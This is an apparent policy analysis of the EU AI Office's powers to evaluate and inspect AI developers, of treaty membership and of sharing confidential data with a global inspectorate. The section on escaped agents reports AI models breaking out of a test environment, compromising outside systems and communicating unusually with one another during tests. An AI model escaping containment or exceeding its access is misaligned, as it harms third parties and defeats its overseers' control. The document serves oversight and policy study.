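The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for fines. A company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

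### What evaluators may see

The same regulation sets out how much of a model the Office can examine. A decision to request access must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection, so that a company cannot frustrate the tests by answering them slowly. Depending on the purpose, the Office can ask for:

- access through an API, as paying customers have
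- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is running

Evaluators may receive any level of access that the company gives its own employees. Through an API, they can test only the finished product, including any filters around the model. With the weights, they could remove the filters, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and check whether they are testing the version that customers use.

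The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging, the automatic recording of what users do. Otherwise, the company's staff can read the test questions in the logs and train the model to handle them before the next round. Nuclear inspectors guard against similar preparation by waiting until they arrive to choose which drums to weigh. But logs also help a company trace anyone who steals the model's weights, so a long evaluation without them could make the weights less secure. The regulation lets the Commission demand that logging be switched off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

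These powers are wide on paper, and in one respect they exceed those of the IAEA, which cannot require a centrifuge maker to let inspectors alter a running machine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after enforcement began, and by early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under it.

### Inspections and the right of entry

Article 75a applies to AI systems under the Office's supervision, such as a model developer's own chatbot. It allows remote and on-site inspections, which can be unannounced under a power taken from the EU's general rules on product safety. The Office's staff may enter a company's business premises, land and other property, copy records, question employees and seal rooms for the duration of the inspection.

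Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the Office must apply for it. The judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot decide whether it is necessary or ask for the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems supervised by the Office |
|---|---|---|
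| Main articles | 91 to 93 and 101 | 75a to 75c |
| Technical access | API, code, weights, hosting infrastructure, internal state | The system, with explanations from the company |
| Entry to premises | None | Business premises, land and property in the EU |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of turnover | 7 percent for banned practices, 3 percent for most other offences |
| Daily penalties | None in Article 101 | Up to 5 percent of average daily income |
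| Withdrawal or recall | Yes | Yes |

The right of entry does not cover model development. The European Parliament and Council granted it for the tasks in the act's section on AI systems, while the powers over models are in a separate section that does not mention premises. The Commission's implementing regulation includes the infrastructure that hosts a model in its list of technical access, but it does not say that officials may visit that infrastructure, and it does not mention the data centres that trained the model. Many of the buildings used for hosting and training may be the same, but a company could still dispute a request about a training run.

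An inspection of a chatbot might reveal evidence about the model behind it. The Office could probably use that evidence, because Article 75a limits the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of the same regulation. Its legal position would be weaker if it opened a case about a chatbot only to search for files about a model. The preamble to the July amendment forbids the Office to get around the limits on one power by relying on a related one, and a company would surely cite that passage in court.

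Geography further limits the right of entry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop their models mainly in the United States, where EU officials cannot enter company premises without permission. Mistral is based in Paris, so an inspection of its chatbot could lead officials into the offices where its engineers build models. European companies therefore face closer inspection than their larger American competitors. German fuel companies had a similar grievance about their French competitors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

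The Office can still ask an American company for remote access to its weights, and a company that wants to keep selling in Europe has a strong reason to agree. That gives the Office leverage, but not Euratom's right to go to any place at any time.

### The first formal requests

In the year before its new powers took effect in August 2026, the Office received information from the companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and planned to continue or even intensify them after that date. It said the Office might use its new powers where dialogue was not enough.

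The AI Office first used its powers three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the Office, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their extra duties.

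Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Commissioner Virkkunen, describes two groups of recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security:

- how they protect their models and data centres, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
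- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen did not name these companies. She said the Office had not written to every provider because it had been in very close contact with some of them for months. If so, the companies that received letters may have been less forthcoming than their competitors, but outsiders cannot tell which companies they are.

The second, larger group consisted of more than 30 AI companies that had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored informal questions about copyright. This was ordinary enforcement of a paperwork duty, much like Euratom's reminders to plants with late reports, so the number of companies is a poor measure of how closely the Office was watching dangerous models.

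Companies are legally required to answer the Commission's requests. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. The second request gives companies that carelessly missed the first another chance to answer, but it also gives reluctant companies more time.

### After the agents escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and to the AI Office. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

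On 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office had judged them insufficient. These reports do not make clear whether the two companies had received new letters or the ones from August.

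The Commission had also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel for 9 October. It appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June for two years, with at most three from any one country. Most work at universities. The Commission says the meeting is about the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor how models behave, and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

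Besides giving advice, the panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk in the EU, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. After the October meeting, the panel also contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked in which cases models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, safety and security. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

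Asking for a list of every breach is a sensible way to start. Until then the Office knew about the cases companies had chosen to disclose, and a complete list would show whether those were exceptions. But the companies are again the main source, and the Office has no cameras or seals of its own to reveal an escape that a company misses or leaves out. Its best independent sources are the victims, outside researchers and employees who use its whistleblower tool.

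The open letter from November urged the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Four months is too short to call the Office timid, since the Commission's fastest fine under the Digital Services Act, in the Temu case, came 23 months after its first questions. But while a shop can sell chargers for two years without becoming much more dangerous, AI companies may replace a model several times in that period, so the Office could end up judging one that nobody uses any more.

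### Does the act cover a model before its release?

The incidents happened during testing, and the act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis by Zhang Ying, combines this exclusion with two other definitions. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. So a company that never releases a model arguably has no duty to document, test or secure it, or to report what the model does. Lawyers whom the press consulted in October also argued that, because of the research exemption, the act doesn't cover testing.

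Virkkunen disagrees. She said on the day of the panel's special meeting that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Constantin reports that she also told the panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission has thus acted as if it is allowed to ask about testing.

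The text of the act gives some support to the view that the Office's powers cover unreleased models. The duty to notify starts when a company knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be long before release. A company must also secure its released systemic-risk models and the infrastructure they run on. If an unreleased model can break out of a test environment on the same infrastructure, the released models may not be safe. OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers because of the models they sell, so the Office can ask how they assess risks in general.

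Another, weaker argument for the Commission is that the act's research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. The act uses that term to mean trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, whereas OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that its models were not supposed to leave.

The Commission probably has the better case for any model that a company later sells, because the way the company tested it is part of how it managed the risk. The critics have the better case for a model that never reaches the market. Perversely, the Office may therefore learn less about a more dangerous model. Suppose a company tests two models and both escape. If it repairs the first and releases it, the Office can ask what happened. If it considers the second too dangerous to release and keeps it for internal use,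 the act may not require it to tell the Office anything.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), which Herbosch wrote with Hannes Bastians, takes a similar middle position, concluding that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel, which advises the Commission, so not all of the Commission's advisers share Virkkunen's confidence in the rules.

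According to Huxiu, outside investigators found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication between models during tests in May, two months before the break-in, and let the training continue. An inspector with access to the company's development work might have asked about it then, but one who had to wait for a release, or for a disclosure after the damage, could not have. The IAEA closed a comparable gap in 1992, after Iraq, by changing the rules on when governments must hand over the designs of new plants.

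Some American states have gone slightly further than the EU. Huxiu notes that California's legal threshold includes the compute used to retrain a model, and that an Illinois law explicitly covers model development. Even in these states, the main disclosure duties begin only when a company deploys the model.

The dispute may remain theoretical as long as companies cooperate, and a company under public pressure has good reason to do so even if it doubts that it has to. The exemption will matter once a company refuses to discuss an unreleased model or the Commission tries to fine a company for what happened during a test, and the Court of Justice will then have to settle the dispute.

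### Forty people on AI safety

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The other staff's work includes promoting the use of AI in Europe and administering the rest of the act, so the Office's total staff is a poor measure of its capacity to test models.

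Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, about four times the size of the safety unit. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because staff outside the unit also deal with model providers, for example on copyright. Pour Demain also campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate is probably high. But the unit does not seem to have grown much since the powers took effect. Press reports in the autumn still put it at about 40 people.

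The July amendment gave the Office more work as well as more powers, since the Office now supervises AI systems that national authorities might otherwise have handled. The amendment's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, which suggests that legislators knew staffing was a problem. By October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk.

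The Office can get outside help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. For evaluations, it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose other experts through an open call. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission. Anthropic offered that agency access to Mythos, the model whose abilities prompted the parliamentary question about staffing.

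But many of the outsiders who can evaluate an advanced model have worked for the companies. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the past 12 months, as well as shared owners, managers or funding. The company under evaluation may object to the choice. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before their release. The Office needs such experience, but a rival company could cite it to challenge an expert's independence. The regulation does not ban experts with recent contracts, so the Commission can weigh each case, but a strict approach would leave it very few candidates.

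## Regional organisations as parties to AI treaties

The AI Office enforces an EU law. Under a global AI treaty, either the EU or its 27 member governments would have to promise other countries that this enforcement would happen. The choice would affect who votes on the treaty's rules, which officials receive the inspectors, and who is at fault if a company turns them away. Euratom and ABACC have signed safeguards agreements with the IAEA in their own names, but an organisation can join a treaty only if the treaty's drafters allow it.

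### How an organisation joins

Since the 1980s, drafters have often done this with a clause for "regional economic integration organisations". The UN disability convention of 2006 has a typical definition: an organisation of states in one region, to which the members have transferred competence (the legal power to act) over matters in the treaty. Such clauses usually work like this:

- The organisation may join beside its members, and some treaties let it join without them.
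- It declares which of the treaty's subjects it has competence over and reports any later changes.
- On those subjects, it casts as many votes as it has members that are parties. It may not vote if any of them does, and they may not vote if it does.
- Its ratification does not count on top of its members' towards the number that the treaty needs to take effect.

A 2016 vote on elephants shows how much the third rule can matter. The EU had joined CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, the year before. At the 2016 conference in Johannesburg, several African countries proposed the strictest level of protection for all African elephants, which needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. The proposal received 62 votes for and 44 against, leaving it nine votes short. The EU cast 28 of the votes against, one for each member state at the time, and a member government that favoured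 the proposal could not vote for it separately. If the EU had had only one vote, the proposal would have passed by 62 to 17.

The declaration of competence is the weak part of the system because it goes out of date whenever a new law extends the EU's powers, and it may be wrong from the start. When Euratom joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Council acknowledged its competence only for radiation protection and emergency preparedness. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Court of Justice annulled part of this declaration because the Council had unjustifiably left out subjects such as the siting and operation of nuclear plants. Until then, the other parties had an official but incorrect account of which obligations Euratom could take on.

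### Who may sign under EU law

Under EU law, only the EU may sign a treaty on a subject within its exclusive competence, unless it authorises its members to do so. Where competence is shared, the EU and its members often both sign. The EU treaties list a few exclusive subjects, such as trade policy. For other subjects, much depends on the Court of Justice's 1971 ERTA ruling, which concerned who could negotiate an agreement on lorry drivers' working hours.

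Five of the Community's six members signed a European agreement on drivers' working hours in 1962, but too few countries ratified it. Negotiations resumed in 1967. In March 1969 the Community adopted its own regulation on driving and rest periods, and a year later the six governments agreed in the Council to continue negotiating as individual states. The Commission sued, arguing that if the governments accepted outside obligations on this subject, the Community could change its own rules only when all six agreed.

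The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 31. 3. 1971 — Case 22/70* (1971), known as ERTA after the road transport agreement, accepted the principle that once the Community has adopted common rules, its members may no longer, alone or together, make commitments to other countries that affect those rules. The Commission still lost the case, because the negotiations had begun before the Community had the power to take them over. The Court's *Opinion 1/76* (1977) added that a power to act inside the Community can imply a power to make the necessary treaties, even if no article mentions one.

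The ERTA rule applies easily to AI. Suppose Germany joined a treaty that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and promised not to burden models trained with less. Germany's duty to its treaty partners would then conflict with its duty under EU law, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

Nuclear material raised a harder question, because neither the Community nor its members had all the necessary powers. In the late 1970s the IAEA's members were drafting a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft, especially during transport. Belgium asked the Court whether the member states could join without Euratom. In Ruling 1/78 (European Court of Justice's *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1978)), the Court said they could not, because parts of the convention fell within Euratom's powers. Euratom could not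 carry out the convention alone either, because only states could prosecute or extradite thieves. Two months later, Britain's energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that the Community "must be associated with member States" in accepting the convention, though its exact role was still undecided (Hansard (1979)).

The final text allowed organisations to join but gave them no votes beyond those of their members. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 2007* (2007), the parties by then were Euratom and 128 states, including every EU member.

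The judges also held that other countries did not need to know exactly how the Community and its members divided their powers, since this was an internal matter that could change over time. This suits the EU better than its treaty partners, who want to know whether the EU or its member states are responsible for each commitment.

### A treaty for states only

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids these questions because only states can join. All EU members belong to it, each with its own vote and national authority. When international inspectors visit a German chemical plant, German officials receive them, and the European Commission has no formal role, although EU law regulates much of what the plant makes. This arrangement always makes clear who must answer for a violation. The disadvantage is that 27 national authorities prepare declarations and host inspections, even for companies with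 plants in several countries.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also open only to states, but it lets them conclude their safeguards agreements jointly, which is how Euratom became a party to one. An AI treaty could do the same. Governments would sign the main treaty, including any limits on military AI, and the EU would join them in a separate agreement on inspecting companies. This would probably be easier to negotiate than EU membership of the main treaty, because countries that object to an EU vote would not have to grant one.

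### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU has already joined one AI treaty, or at least has done everything it can to join. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU signed that day, as did the United States, Britain and seven other countries. Signing did not yet bind the EU, which had three more steps to complete:

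1. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).
2. The Council approved the convention on 21 April.
3. The EU deposited its ratification on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The convention was still not in force in late October 2026. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four more signatories had ratified in early December, the convention would not have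 taken effect until April 2027.

The EU's legal position makes the three ratifications harder to obtain. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) applies the ERTA rule. The convention covers much the same ground as the AI Act, so joining it could affect EU rules. The EU therefore has exclusive competence, and its members should not join. All 27 EU members belong to the Council of Europe, which leaves its 19 other members to supply the three ratifications. Fifteen of these have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

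Voting is also unsettled. Under the usual clause, an organisation has as many votes as it has members that are parties, so the EU would have none, because its member states are not parties. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention. If all 21 signatories ratified, that would give it a majority, with 27 of 47 votes. Other countries might well object, and any one of them could block the plan, because the parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus. If the EU fails to get its 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states be allowed to join too. That would give the EU the votes, but it would also add 27 parties to a treaty that the EU considers within its exclusive competence.

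### Reports instead of inspections

A majority in the Conference of the Parties would have little effect, because the Conference has few powers. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says these recommendations are not binding. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and a party can leave with three to four months' notice.

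Each party to the convention appoints its own oversight body, and there are no international inspectors. The body must be independent and have enough power, expertise and money. Under the explanatory report, these bodies can be part of government departments as long as they are sufficiently distant from the people they oversee. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures.

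The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is worded a little more strictly than the AI Act's research exemption, which lawyers have debated since OpenAI's models broke out of a test. But the Conference could only discuss such a case.

This light monitoring is reasonable for a convention mainly concerned with how governments and companies treat people, but it is a poor model for a treaty meant to stop someone from secretly training a dangerous system. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the convention has to be understood as a product of the Council of Europe, an origin that shaped how it covers public authorities and private companies. Joining was easy for the EU partly because the convention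 adds almost nothing to what the AI Act already required.

### The national-security limit

The convention does not cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so a system that both a spy agency and a hospital use is still covered when the hospital uses it.

EU law has a similar limit. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. When the Council approved the convention, it told the Commission not to discuss national-security activities at the Conference or take any position on them. Each member state may send one official with the Commission's delegation, and these officials can watch whether the Commission follows that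 instruction.

The EU's nuclear work is similarly divided. *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU* (Södersten, 2019) describes an "inner face", the Euratom safeguards inside the Union, and an "outer face", its foreign and security policy. This division would affect how the EU approves an AI treaty. If the treaty's main aim were to regulate products on the European market, the Council could normally approve it by a qualified majority with Parliament's consent, as it did with the convention. Foreign-policy rules would probably apply to a treaty aimed mainly at international security, and a single government could veto it.

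### What an inspection treaty would require

Suppose a future treaty sets a limit on training compute and lets international inspectors check data centres. Three kinds of model would fall under different authorities in the EU:

- For models on the European market, the AI Act already has common rules, so the EU's claim to exclusive competence is strong.
- For models that a company trains but never releases, the claim is weaker, because the act arguably does not cover them. The EU could extend the act first, which would strengthen its claim under ERTA.
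- For models that armies or intelligence services train for themselves, the member states are responsible.

A treaty that covered all three would almost certainly need both the EU and its members as parties, as the convention on nuclear material did. The Council has kept this option open, since its decision on the Council of Europe convention calls for a new assessment of who is competent for each future agreement, including any on AI.

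Joint membership is slow because every national parliament may have to approve the treaty. The EU signed a trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and some members had not ratified it nine years later. The EU applied most of that agreement provisionally, but provisional inspections of French or German military computers are hard to imagine. Excluding military models from the treaty would be faster, but inspectors would then need a way to confirm that a data centre's "military" chips were not training a commercial model, and the EU could not promise them the access needed to check.

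The division of powers also determines who would answer for a breach. The UN climate convention has a rule for an organisation that joins without any of its members: it takes on all the obligations. If both join, they decide between themselves who is responsible for what. Applied to an AI treaty, with invented cases, this would give roughly the following results:

| Breach | Only the EU is a party | The EU and its members are parties |
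|---|---|---|
| The AI Office ignores a model on the EU market that exceeds the limit | EU | EU |
| Polish police refuse to help inspectors enter an office | EU, which can then take Poland to its own court | Poland, the EU or both |
| The French army trains a model above the limit | EU, though it cannot stop the army | France |

The last case shows why the EU would be unwise to join a treaty on military AI without its member states. The other parties would also gain little, because they could complain only to an organisation with no authority over the French army.

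The Polish case could lead to a long argument between Brussels and Warsaw while the inspectors wait for access. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, any party may ask an organisation and its members which of them is responsible. If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they are jointly and severally liable. This gives them a strong reason to settle the question quickly, though member states may dislike the risk of paying for one another's failures. Such a rule would be more useful in an AI treaty than a detailed declaration of competence, which could be out of date by the time of a breach.

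### Other regional organisations

No other regional organisation has powers over AI comparable to the EU's. The African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the South American trade bloc Mercosur can make some international agreements, but this does not give them authority over the companies in their regions.

| Organisation | How its rules bind members | Its position on AI |
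|---|---|---|
| African Union | Members ratify its conventions individually | A continental strategy from 2024, not binding |
| ASEAN | Members decide by consensus and carry out agreements themselves | A voluntary guide to AI governance from 2024 |
| Mercosur | Members decide by consensus and usually have to put decisions into national law | No common AI law |

Mercosur comes closest in formal terms, because its founding rules let its council negotiate and sign agreements with other countries on the bloc's behalf. But it has no equivalent of the Commission that can inspect or fine companies. If one of these organisations joined an AI treaty today, it would have to rely on each member government to comply.

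A treaty clause written for the EU would therefore benefit only the EU for some time, and other governments could reasonably ask why Europe should get special treatment. Industrial countries outside Euratom made the same complaint about nuclear inspections. ABACC offers a partial answer, because it is a party to its agreement with the IAEA even though it cannot make laws or punish companies. Argentina and Brazil also signed the agreement and remain responsible for their own commitments. Countries in other regions could make a joint AI inspectorate a party to an agreement in the same way, without first giving it the EU's powers.

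## Passing firms' confidential data to a global inspectorate

A global inspectorate would want to see what the AI Office has learned from companies, no matter who signs an AI treaty for Europe. That would include the answers OpenAI and Anthropic gave when the Office questioned them about models that escaped from tests. Lawyers call it onward transfer when an authority gives another authority information it obtained from a company. Euratom does this with nuclear accounts every month. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, and companies and governments have good reasons to be wary of one.

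### What the IAEA receives

The 1973 agreement, in the version on Likumi.lv, requires the Commission to give the IAEA:

- the design of each plant, including its capacity, general layout and accounting methods
- every change in stock, batch by batch, with the weight, the composition and the areas that the batch left and entered
- a material balance after each stocktaking, with a list of all the batches present
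- an explanation of any of these reports, if the IAEA asks for one

The IAEA therefore learns the weight, enrichment, sender and recipient of the drum of uranium powder, but not its price or how the factory presses the powder into pellets. A competitor with a year of these reports could still work out who supplies whom and how busy each factory is. The operators cannot stop the Commission from sending the reports, because the agreement obliges it to.

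ABACC has a similar duty under the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) to give the IAEA the information it needs about nuclear material and plants. According to NTI, Argentina and Brazil send ABACC inventory changes, material balances and lists of physical stock.

In return, both agreements forbid the IAEA from passing what it learns to any government, organisation or person. The exceptions are the Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit, and staff who need the information for their work. The IAEA can publish even a summary only if the Board decides to and those concerned agree.

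As in Argentina and Brazil, the most sensitive plant designs in Europe can stay on the Community's premises, as long as IAEA staff can still read them. The Community has to request this arrangement, so a German fuel company would first have to persuade the Commission.

The 1973 agreement also protects secret production steps by letting the Community or a government ask for a separate material balance area around them. Inspectors then weigh the uranium that enters and leaves the area without needing to see what happens inside, much as they later worked around Brazil's screens at Resende. An AI company could likewise let inspectors count its chips and read its electricity meter without revealing its training methods. But uranium does not disappear, so the two weights have to match, whereas inspectors cannot tell from a finished model how much compute went into it.

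### What the AI Office may share

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU forbids EU officials, even after they leave office, to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, "their business relations or their cost components". In 2006 an EU court set three conditions for this protection: only a limited number of people know the information, disclosing it could cause serious harm, and the interests at stake deserve protection.

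A model's training compute could easily meet these conditions. The model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is about 17 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $33 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A competitor who also knew the number of tokens could calculate the model's size:

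2.4 × 10^25 / (6 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^11 parameters.

One number can thus reveal both a cost and a design choice.

The EU AI Act lets overseers, but not the public, see such secrets. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) examines this approach as "qualified transparency". Article 78 of the act requires everyone who applies it to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A global inspectorate might want to recheck a finding after the authorities have deleted the data. The 1973 agreement avoids this problem by requiring nuclear records to be kept for at least five years.

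Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", if an arrangement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. This could cover a Japanese or American regulator, but the article does not mention international organisations. The omission probably matters, because Article 2 of the act names foreign authorities and international organisations separately, and EU data protection law has rules for transfers to both. Article 78 allows the arrangement to be "multilateral", but the recipient still has to be a country's regulator. That regulator could pass the information on to the inspectorate only if the arrangement allowed it.

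Another obstacle is Article 75a(8) of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026. It allows the Office to use the information it collects about AI systems such as chatbots only for the purposes of the Act. Checking compliance with a limit in a global treaty is a different purpose, unless the EU writes that limit into the Act.

Article 75a(8) does not cover models, and the articles on models have no such clause in the 2024 text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. But under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its purpose and cover only information needed to assess the company's compliance with the act. So the Office could not demand compute figures merely because a global inspectorate wanted them. At most, it could pass on what it had obtained for its own work.

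Even that is uncertain. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice ruled that national competition authorities could use information from the Commission's files as a reason to open their own case, but not as evidence in it.

### The procedure for model cases

The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, which sets the procedure for cases involving AI models, has more detailed secrecy rules, but none provides for a global inspectorate. Article 3 requires outside experts who evaluate a model to follow Article 78 and the general duty of secrecy. The Commission checks the experts' information security before appointing them and can dismiss them if that security proves inadequate.

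Article 8 applies when the Commission is preparing to fine a company and its file contains other companies' secrets. The accused company's staff see only redacted documents. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full versions, but the Commission must know their names, and they must not tell their client what they have read. The Commission can also make them read the documents on its premises. It could adapt this procedure for inspectors if the law allowed it.

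Article 9 forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets from a case that could end in a fine, with limited exceptions. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also find an "overriding interest" in disclosure, but the company then has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission must wait at least another week before disclosing. Using this exception to inform a global inspectorate would be risky because Article 78 would still apply.

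Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that under the AI Act a company can often delay or obstruct a regulator merely by claiming that information is confidential. Article 9 partly addresses this criticism, but only in cases the Commission has formally opened, and Article 91 does not exempt a company from answering on the grounds that the answer contains trade secrets. The criticism is stronger when a regulator passes the information on, because each new recipient gives the company another decision to challenge in court.

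The safest legal basis would be an agreement between the EU and the global inspectorate. Such agreements bind the EU's institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU laws, including the AI Act. The agreement could therefore require the AI Office to send reports, as the 1973 agreement requires Euratom to do.

An EU agreement to pass firms' confidential data to a global inspectorate would have to respect the EU's treaties and fundamental rights. In 2017 the Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data, partly because Canadian authorities could have passed the data to other countries without sufficient safeguards. EU law protects personal data more strictly than business secrets, but the Court would probably also ask what an inspectorate could do with European companies' files.

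### Consent in competition cases

Competition authorities have dealt with passing firms' confidential data to foreign counterparts for decades, because the same merger or cartel often affects several countries. The European Commission signed a cooperation agreement with the US government in 1991. In 1994 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission did not have the power to conclude it alone, and the Council then had to approve it. The AI Office could face the same objection if it signed a binding confidentiality arrangement with a global inspectorate by itself.

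The EU-US agreement lets the two sides inform each other about cases and coordinate their work, but it does not override the laws that protect companies' secrets. To share a company's confidential documents, they need its consent, known as a waiver. Merging companies often give one because they want quick and compatible decisions. A company suspected of running a cartel has no such motive, unless it has already confessed in return for leniency. Similarly, an AI company with good test results would probably sign a waiver, while one that had exceeded a compute limit probably would not.

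The EU and Switzerland went further in an agreement signed in 2013. Their competition authorities can exchange information without a company's consent if both are investigating the same or related conduct. The requesting authority must explain its request in writing, and the other may refuse. The recipient may use the information only for the purpose stated in the request, and not to punish individuals. The authorities still need a company's consent to share what it submitted to obtain leniency.

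This shows that EU law can accept onward transfer without consent, but Switzerland was an easy partner. Its competition rules resemble the EU's, and its courts can hear cases against officials who reveal secrets. International organisations, however, usually have immunity from national courts. The 1973 agreement provides for claims against the IAEA by the Community or a state but does not mention claims by companies. An AI company whose secrets leaked from a global inspectorate might therefore have to ask a government to seek compensation.

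### Leaks and stolen weights

The European Commission has failed to protect a confidential source before. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence of the company's illegal contracts. The Commission later handed Roche copies of documents that helped it identify Adams, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of the damage Adams suffered. AI company employees who use the AI Office's whistleblower tool would run a similar risk, and the risk would grow if the Office shared their reports more widely.

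Hackers can steal confidential data even when officials are careful with it. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. They obtained documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their covid vaccine. Some of the stolen material appeared online, and the agency said that the hackers had altered some of the correspondence before it appeared.

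Stolen weights could do much more harm. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied over a one-gigabit connection in less than two hours. A thief could then run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A company that spends heavily on protecting its weights will not want a second copy at an inspectorate with weaker security.

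Test results can be dangerous too, because the record of a cyberattack test may contain working attack code.

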